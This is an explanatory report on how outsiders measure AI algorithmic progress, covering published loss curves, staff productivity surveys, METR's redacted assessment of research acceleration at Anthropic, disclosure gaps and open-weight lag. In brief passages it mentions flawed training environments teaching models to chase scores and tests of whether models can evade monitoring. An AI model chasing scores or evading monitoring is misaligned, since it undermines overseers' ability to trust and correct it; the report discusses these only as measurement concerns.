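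This makes it less likely that the whole break comes from testing on code, but the evidence is indirect. The correlations were weaker for individual datasets, and OpenAI reports loss on only one. Models from 8 billion to a trillion parameters also tend to rank in a similar order on any text, because the largest are better at everything. OpenAI could still have increased its share of code at the start of 2026 and lowered its loss on code by more than its loss on prose. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the same series for ordinary text.

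### Microsoft's comparable figure

Losses from different companies usually cannot be compared, because each company uses its own test text and tokenizer. Microsoft released a figure that can be compared with OpenAI's. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, gives a log-perplexity of 0.819 for a model called MAI-2 Base. Microsoft measured it on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, and the model uses OpenAI's tokenizer. Suleyman says the result is in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

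The figure shows that a second company has reached a loss well below GPT-4.5's 0.876. It is also weak evidence against the idea that OpenAI's models do well on the test only because they have trained on closely related internal code. But it doesn't show which company's methods are more efficient. The same loss is consistent with Microsoft's methods being three times as efficient as OpenAI's, if MAI-2 Base took a third of the compute that OpenAI used to reach 0.819, or a third as efficient, if it took three times as much.

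Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test set a special case and suggests that other companies report bits per byte. This measure is a model's total loss on a text, in bits, divided by the text's size in bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer. For example, a loss of 0.80 nats per token, at an average of four bytes per token, equals 0.80/(4 × 0.693), or about 0.29 bits per byte. Companies would still have to agree on texts that none of them had used in training.

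### Anthropic's curve and the objections to loss as a yardstick

Anthropic's loss also falls over time. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, describes the curve's last three points as unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, on the company's capability index.

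Two companies have reported sharp falls in loss in the same year. That makes it somewhat less likely that a flaw in OpenAI's test produced the break, although both companies may have increased their emphasis on code. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the heights of the two curves are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Only the shapes can be compared, and with care, since the same relative gain in effective compute produces a bigger drop on a text with more reducible loss.

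Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which can be large. He compared the losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. IT之家 gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
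|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss fell by only 0.002. With an exponent of 0.05 and the two values of E used above, that fall requires 7% to 10% more effective compute, so almost all of the gain must have come from other sources. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

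Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue if loss stopped falling. Using open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The most capable open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace remained without any improvement in loss. He is unsure whether this applies to closed models, or would hold if a limit on loss had pushed developers to put all their effort into post-training.

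An efficiency estimate based on loss would therefore miss about half of the progress in Ivanov's data and nearly all of the progress from GPT-4o to o3. Such an estimate leaves out gains from post-training, which is an advantage for measuring pretraining alone.

Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure if it becomes a target. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable. A company close to a limit on loss might find subtler ways to make its models look worse. Companies have no obvious reason to do this in a voluntary record of past models, so the objection applies much more to future limits than to the figures already published.

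A limit on pretraining might also make developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers risky because flawed training environments can teach models to chase scores. He would combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working within the companies. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, considers loss much better than compute alone because it reflects efficiency gains that a limit on compute would miss.

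机器之心 reports that, with Anthropic's release, co-founder Sam McCandlish said people often overestimate how much compute the company's models need. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. IT之家 attributes the disclosure to Kaplan instead.

OpenAI's series lacks this kind of figure. A ceiling on compute limits how much of an improvement can come from larger training runs. If a company's best model in 2023 had used 10²⁵ FLOP and its best in 2026 used less than 10²⁶, physical compute would explain less than a tenfold gain, and better methods and data would have to supply the rest. But the statement gives an upper limit for most models instead of a number for each one, and it covers only released models, so it does not show how much compute Anthropic used for the unreleased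 November model, whose loss fell so sharply.

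## Reports from insiders and from investigators given access

AI companies can measure their own efficiency directly by running old and new methods side by side, and their leaders sometimes give a figure in public. The best-known figure is Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that efficiency was improving about 4x a year. It updated a 2020 figure of 1.68x a year, equivalent to the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers.

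The newer figure seems to include better use of hardware, so the difference between the two figures does not show how much progress sped up. Amodei gave no reference method, scale or range, so outsiders cannot test the 4x figure or say exactly what it measures.

He is nevertheless well placed to guess. According to a METR list that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic has historical data on algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, on data efficiency, and on how fully it uses its chips. A guess by someone with access to such records is decent evidence that progress is fast, but much weaker evidence that the rate is 4x rather than, say, 3x or 6x.

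Leaders also have something to gain from the figures they give. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic published unaudited statistics about its own automation days after filing to go public, when signs of rapid progress would have appealed to investors. But Anthropic has a reason to understate its pace too. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI about doubles the speed of progress, and the company plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring by then.

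### What staff report about their own speed

Companies also ask their employees how much AI helps them. Anthropic staff put the gain at about 4x for Claude Mythos Preview, which was still unreleased in April 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls in October 2026, staff put it at about 12x for the best internal model, double their figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

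According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true 4x gain would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between its current situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. The post's author thinks this is very unlikely.

People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards they believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown itself is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

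In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked separately about AI's effects on the speed and the value of work, because people may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that would not have been worth doing without it.

In its February 2026 risk report, which used a staff survey, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. It also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this view on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

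Counts of code are more objective than surveys but no easier to interpret. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies a large gain. All the economic models Kwa tried imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption about the code is doubtful because AI may write more lines for the same job.

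In another internal test, Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about 3x with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52x with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The test shows that the models have become very good at optimising code, but Anthropic's real training runs cannot have sped up by 52x in the same way. Large training runs already reached 38% to 55% of their chips' peak speed in 2024, so faster execution alone could speed them up by less than 3x.

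### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Surveys and code counts describe the work that goes into research. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR tried to measure the resulting progress from Anthropic's internal data. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). It held about 15 staff interviews and received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and data on algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic.

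The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the trend in AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, the last of which finished training in September or October.

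Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave between 1.1x and 2.9x, though most were close to 2x. The estimate fell to 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, which would make the doubling less impressive, or it may tune its models less to the benchmarks than they do, in which case the comparison with other companies would understate its progress. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the question with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

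METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. METR judged this range after considering the unpublished evidence, and it is wider than the 95% interval, which covers only the benchmark trend. Some team members disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

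METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's use of compute was still growing, and this contributed to its progress, but the growth had not sped up.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. The 80% applies only to the acceleration, so if Anthropic used to improve by one unit a year and now improves by two, AI would account for 0.8 of the additional unit, and the company would improve by about 1.2 units a year without it. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

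Little of the evidence for this attribution is public. The acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and a hiring spree or a single breakthrough would not easily explain why it has lasted. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. One described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". But two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring as a major cause, and another favored an explanation that Anthropic redacted, saying only that it was a factor other than AI.

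Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. If the company had moved compute from safety to capabilities research, progress could have sped up without any help from AI.

METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress within 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

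### What a doubled pace implies about efficiency

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as effective compute, which is physical compute times the compute multiplier. If effective compute starts to grow twice as fast while physical compute grows at its old rate, the multiplier must supply all of the additional growth, so its growth rate must more than double. This does not mean that the multiplier itself has doubled.

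If compute and efficiency each grew 4x a year, effective compute grew 16x a year. Doubling that pace means squaring the yearly factor, which gives 256x. If compute still grows 4x a year, efficiency must grow 64x, which is three times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale, since 64 is 4³. If efficiency had contributed twice as much as compute to the earlier growth, also on a logarithmic scale, it would need to grow 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra's estimate is about 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report.

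This calculation assumes that a point on the index always represents the same proportional increase in effective compute. Nobody has established that for AECI, and the size of the increase is unclear. METR's trend since October 2025 rises by about 29 points a year. In Epoch AI's index, ten times the compute added about 15 points in the Llama 2 family but less than 5 in Llama 3.1. If the same rates applied to AECI, 29 points a year would correspond to an 86-fold yearly increase in effective compute at the Llama 2 rate and more than 600,000-fold at the Llama 3.1 rate. AECI also rises when developers spend more on reinforcement learning or let models reason for longer. METR's result therefore cannot confirm or refute Amodei's 4x.

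Cotra also uses the doubled pace to check the staff polls. If researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress in efficiency grows with the square root of labor. Making that progress 2x to 3x faster would then require 4x to 9x as much effective labor. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10x, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported. But the calculation assumes that AI caused the speedup, so the match only weakly supports METR's attribution.

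### A single jump or a steeper trend

METR's public evidence comes from a small number of models, and critics have fitted other trends to the same data. Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would normally bring a one-off jump in ability. When he allows for such a jump, the trend afterwards is about 1.4 times as steep as before. That ratio is below the 95% interval for the AECI trend but within METR's overall range.

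dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, tried several versions of METR's graph. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fit the data quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give researchers time to make use of it, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay's own guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

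If a larger training run caused the jump, that seems to conflict with METR's finding about compute. dprkay suggests that METR may mean only that compute growth did not accelerate. Another possibility is that Mythos Preview was on the existing compute trend while later, smaller models such as Opus 4.7 were well below it. Readers of the public report can't check either explanation, because Anthropic removed the figures that would show how much compute each model used.

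Mowshowitz points out that the newer unreleased models do not fit the theory that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate, though someone looking only at public models could argue for it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark trend was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is true, but outsiders cannot use the unpublished evidence to decide between 1.4x and 1.9x.

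nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, accepts that the trend became steeper but doubts that AI assistance was the cause. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's improved at a steady rate until late 2025 and then also sped up about twofold. Each company has had one such break, so Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited OpenAI's earlier break to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time.

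This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It would also change the forecast, because a late switch to a known method can double the pace once but gives no reason to expect another doubling. METR's case that AI is the main cause today depends on evidence from after the break, most of which is secret.

The index could overstate or understate progress. It covers tasks that are easy to check, on which models may have improved faster than on ordinary work, and Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the index may also miss some important gains, since AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not begun rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

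### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published its highest-level conclusions freely, but says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative for them. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

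Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He believed Anthropic had made the right choice but said the company was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

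McCandlish's argument is strong for descriptions of particular methods but weaker for a yearly efficiency multiplier, from which a rival would learn little about how to achieve it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. That judgment is fairly independent, but METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

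The investigation showed how little a company's public wording can convey. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

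### OpenAI's account of its own research

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI, but it has not published a comparable estimate of how much faster its models are improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

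These figures measure how much AI the company uses, and an agent that runs for eight hours may accomplish much less than a person would in that time. OpenAI also reports that agents' success rates rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents produced.

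OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Its computing power also grew substantially over that period, so AI assistance cannot explain the whole increase. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest because the tasks that are hardest to automate will increasingly limit it.

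In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate progress on real research. Between June and October, the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's time-horizon chart would predict. Real tasks are messier and harder to grade than benchmark tasks, which supports METR's decision to limit its estimate to well-specified work. However, Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has not released equally detailed data, so its own doubling cannot be checked in the same way.

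## How unpublished methods distort an outsider's forecast

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 with a long research paper that gave the model's size, training data and compute. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the make-up of the dataset and the training method, citing competition and safety. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes the documentation for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the GPT-5 models as a fragmented mixture of launch posts, model pages and system cards (documents about a model's tests and risks).

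Forecasters need these missing figures, which OpenAI's own staff used to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately shortly after its training run had started. They fitted a scaling law to small models trained in the same way, with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The GPT-4 Technical Report plots the predicted loss against compute, but with GPT-4's compute set to 1, so readers can see the shape of the curve but not how much compute any point represents.

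*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Part of the latest fall comes from a stricter test, with 55 new questions, and from the addition of xAI and two Chinese companies. Other signs of decline do not depend on the scoring. Fourteen companies prepared reports for the index in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

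OpenAI and Anthropic both scored zero on the nine questions about compute and on the five about the size and composition of their training data. Only IBM and Writer, neither of which competes at the frontier, disclosed how much compute their final training run used. Wan and colleagues also found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute. They suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data, and that companies may see their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage.

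### When nobody knows the compute

As with OpenAI's losses, an outsider who doesn't know a model's compute cannot tell how much of its improvement came from spending and how much from better methods. If a new model performs as if it had 100 times its predecessor's effective compute, its methods might be no more efficient, if the developer used 100 times as much physical compute, or 200 times as efficient, if the developer used half as much.

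According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, but Epoch AI estimates that it used less compute than GPT-4.5. A forecaster who extended the trend would have wrongly attributed GPT-5's gains to a larger training run. Estimates of the compute used in xAI's largest run also differ tenfold, from about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so any efficiency estimate for that model is uncertain by the same factor.

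These uncertainties can carry over into published findings. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, three MIT researchers divided the differences between 809 models' MMLU-Pro scores into the effects of compute, progress shared by all developers, each developer's own advantage, and a remainder for each model. They conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, based on a comparison of Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5. They list GPT-4.5's training compute as about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but for large closed models like this one they had to rely on estimates from a third-party website.

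That figure is probably much too high, since Transformer names xAI as the only company that might have reached even 10²⁷ by late 2025. The regression also gives reason to doubt it, because it fits GPT-4.5's score only by treating the model as about 40 times less efficient, relative to its developer and period, than Llama 2 70B was. Overestimating GPT-4.5's compute would produce the same apparent inefficiency.

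Scores rose by 2.5 units on the study's logarithmic scale, and the regression estimate of compute's contribution is 2.9 units, more than the whole improvement. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the listed compute, and the regression's other numbers stayed the same, that contribution would fall to about 2.1 units. Compute would still be the largest factor, but it would no longer explain the whole improvement. The researchers repeated their analysis without the models whose compute came from the website and still found that compute mattered most, but that check excludes the closed models whose compute is in doubt.

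The study finds clear evidence that developers have proprietary advantages, which explain 14–18% of the differences in performance. Its estimate of the size of OpenAI's advantage is much less certain. The central estimate is that OpenAI uses compute about 10 times as efficiently as small developers do, but the range within one standard error is 1.4 to 79 times. Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After adjusting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, so a single release is a poor guide to what its developer knows.

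### The delay between discovery and release

Let A(t) be the efficiency of a laboratory's best methods at time t, in years, and let d be the delay before the public sees a model that uses them. The public then sees A(t − d). If efficiency grows 4x a year,

A(t) = 4^t and A(t − d) = 4^t / 4^d

Suppose a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency grows 4x a year and it publishes its methods after a constant delay of d years. The efficiency the public sees is then lower than the laboratory's by a factor of 4^d, but it grows at the same rate. With a delay of nine months, an outsider would measure the growth rate correctly but underestimate the laboratory's current efficiency by a factor of 4^0.75, or about 2.8.

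A forecaster predicting when the public will get a model with a certain ability can ignore a constant delay between internal progress and public release, because it affects past and future releases equally. But to estimate what a laboratory can already do internally, the forecaster has to include the efficiency gains from its unpublished methods.

If the delay changes, it also distorts the growth rate. When the delay lengthens by three months every year, outsiders see only nine months of progress each calendar year, and true growth of 4x a year looks like 2.8x.

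| Change in the delay each year | Progress that comes into view each year | Apparent rate if the true rate is 4x |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months shorter | 15 months | 5.7x |
| None | 12 months | 4x |
| 3 months longer | 9 months | 2.8x |
| 6 months longer | 6 months | 2x |

Outsiders could therefore mistake a race to release models sooner for faster research, and more caution about releases for a slowdown in research.

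Outsiders also notice any acceleration late. Suppose true growth jumps from 4x to 16x a year and the publication delay stays at nine months. For the first nine months the public trend stays at 4x a year, while the gap between the laboratory's efficiency and publicly known efficiency grows from 2.8x to 8x. If outsiders then need six months of releases to tell the new trend from noise, they recognise the acceleration 15 months after it began. By then the laboratory's efficiency has grown 32-fold since the change, and the public has seen a fourfold gain at the new pace.

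During the delay, researchers test a method in small experiments, wait for the next large training run, spend perhaps three months on that run, and then test the model before its release. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. OpenAI's 2026 models drew on about two years of accumulated research, so some of their methods must have waited much longer than others. Laboratories do not publish when they discovered a method or finished a training run, so outsiders have no good way to tell whether the delay is growing.

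### Several gains in one release

New methods also reach the public in batches. Suppose a company improves its methods steadily by 4x a year and releases one model every twelve months. An analyst who measures from just before one release to just after the next sees two fourfold jumps, or 16x in little more than a year, while one who measures from just after a release to just before the next sees no progress. Measuring over many releases reduces this error, but the pace may have changed since the earliest ones.

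Outsiders also can't tell from the batches which method produced the gain. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, is more open than most about this. It says two architectural changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient at scaling as Kimi K2, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. But this figure is the company's own, and it doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

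Kimi K3 differs from its predecessor in other ways. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* attributes many of the model's gains to its size and some to distillation from Claude. Without Moonshot's figure, an outsider could not separate the effects of size and distillation from that of the new architecture. Most closed developers do not release even a figure for the combined effect of their changes.

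### What companies choose to publish

Outsiders learn about methods mainly from companies that want to share them. Barnett's list of 36 pretraining innovations, for example, comes from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with unusually detailed reports. Ablations have the same limitation, because academic groups can test only the techniques they know about.

The public record is especially thin on training data. In a September 2026 report, Mozilla counted 16 notable open-weight releases. None came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If Patel and Han are right that data accounts for most of the progress in pretraining, a forecaster who relied on published research would overestimate the role of architectures and optimisers, which it describes in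 much more detail.

The effect of this selection on the measured pace is less clear. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* predicts that leaving out closed models with unknown compute makes the estimates too low. That would be true if the closed laboratories were improving their methods faster than everyone else. But companies with little compute have a strong reason to use it well, and Epoch AI thinks they may also take more risks on unusual ideas, since a failed training run costs them less. A sample of open-weight models could then overstate the industry's average progress.

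### Why methods get out anyway

Companies cannot keep a method secret for long if their researchers leave for rival companies or talk to friends there. When a company releases a product that works, rivals also learn that the goal is attainable and can put more effort into reaching it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile.

For example, in 2021 a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of the release of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's architecture but not the details or the training innovations, and they rediscovered much of the method but not all of it. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the compute.

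Reasoning models spread even faster. Several laboratories released their own within months of o1, and Epoch AI has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. If it is true, OpenAI's closest competitor caught up on this method much faster than the gap of several months between public releases suggests.

Leaks can help outsiders estimate how much compute a model took to train. Leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the usual precision. If the run reached 30% to 46% of that speed, as large runs did between 2019 and 2022, GPT-4's training took between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chip count and training time therefore narrow the estimate to within a factor of two, provided the leak is accurate.

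Secrecy still has some value. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need about three months for a new training run, and it would usually have to run its own experiments first. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If copying were easy, they could skip many of those experiments. Epoch AI also points out that methods spread in both directions, since the leading laboratories hire from smaller ones and read their papers.

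### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek published unusually full technical reports along with its weights. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 on a composite of four benchmarks, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o.

Anyone can estimate V3's training compute from DeepSeek's report. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the approximation 6ND gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same calculation is impossible for GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not published either number.

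DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million by multiplying 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure includes pretraining, V3's post-training, and an extra stage that taught the model to handle longer passages. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the later reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1.

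Two companies in the transparency index show how much a figure like this can leave out. IBM estimated that one of its small models cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Writer, the other company, put the total for its model at $7–8 million and attributed about 80% to the final run. Applying these shares to V3's $5.6 million would give DeepSeek's project a total cost of $7 million at 80% and $28 million at 20%. DeepSeek's real share could easily fall outside the 20–80% range, since neither company was building a frontier model.

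The published cost is therefore useful for comparing final training runs, as long as the figures cover the same things. It is not what it would cost a newcomer to develop V3 from scratch. It might be fairly close to what a newcomer would pay for computing to repeat the run with DeepSeek's recipe, but DeepSeek did not publish the composition of its training data.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* notes that R1 powered the first consumer chatbot to show its full chain of thought before answering. This gave outsiders a working example of a method that OpenAI had demonstrated but not fully explained.

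Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including its base model, and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure is a speculative guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added little compute in post-training. If o1 actually took a third as much, R1's advantage shrinks from 10x to about 3x. Even a true tenfold difference would be a poor guide to the yearly pace of progress. A tenfold gain every four months would compound to 1,000x in a year, but DeepSeek was following a company that had just shown the approach worked. Epoch AI thinks many claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

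### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed ones on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. R1 had been 130 days behind when it came out.

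The lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. A comparison made on the release date of a strong open-weight model will make the lag look unusually short.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months in September 2026, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Earlier that year, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't tune a model as easily to questions they have never seen, so three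 months is probably too short for general ability.

The lag is also measured from the closed model's public release, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company used a model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matched it three months after the release, the measured lag is three months even though the ability took nine months to reach everyone.

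This may differ from the delay d in the model above, because an open-weight developer can match a closed model's score without matching its methods. It might use a larger training run or distill a closed model. The match would show that its methods were at least as good only if it used no more compute than the closed developer and no help from the closed model. Checking that requires knowing how much compute the closed developer used.

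### Can the total be predictable when the parts are not?

Secrecy would matter less if forecasters could predict total progress without knowing the individual methods. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 independent ideas in a year. Each has an even chance of working and, if it works, makes training 15% more efficient. About ten should succeed, for a total gain of 4x, and in a typical year the result would fall between 3.0x and 5.5x. The total would be fairly predictable even though nobody would know in advance which ideas would work.

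The averaging fails if progress comes from a few large gains. If two independent ideas each have an even chance of giving a 4x gain, there is a one in four chance of no progress, an even chance of 4x, and a one in four chance of 16x. The middle outcome is still 4x, but a forecaster who predicted it would be off by a factor of four half the time.

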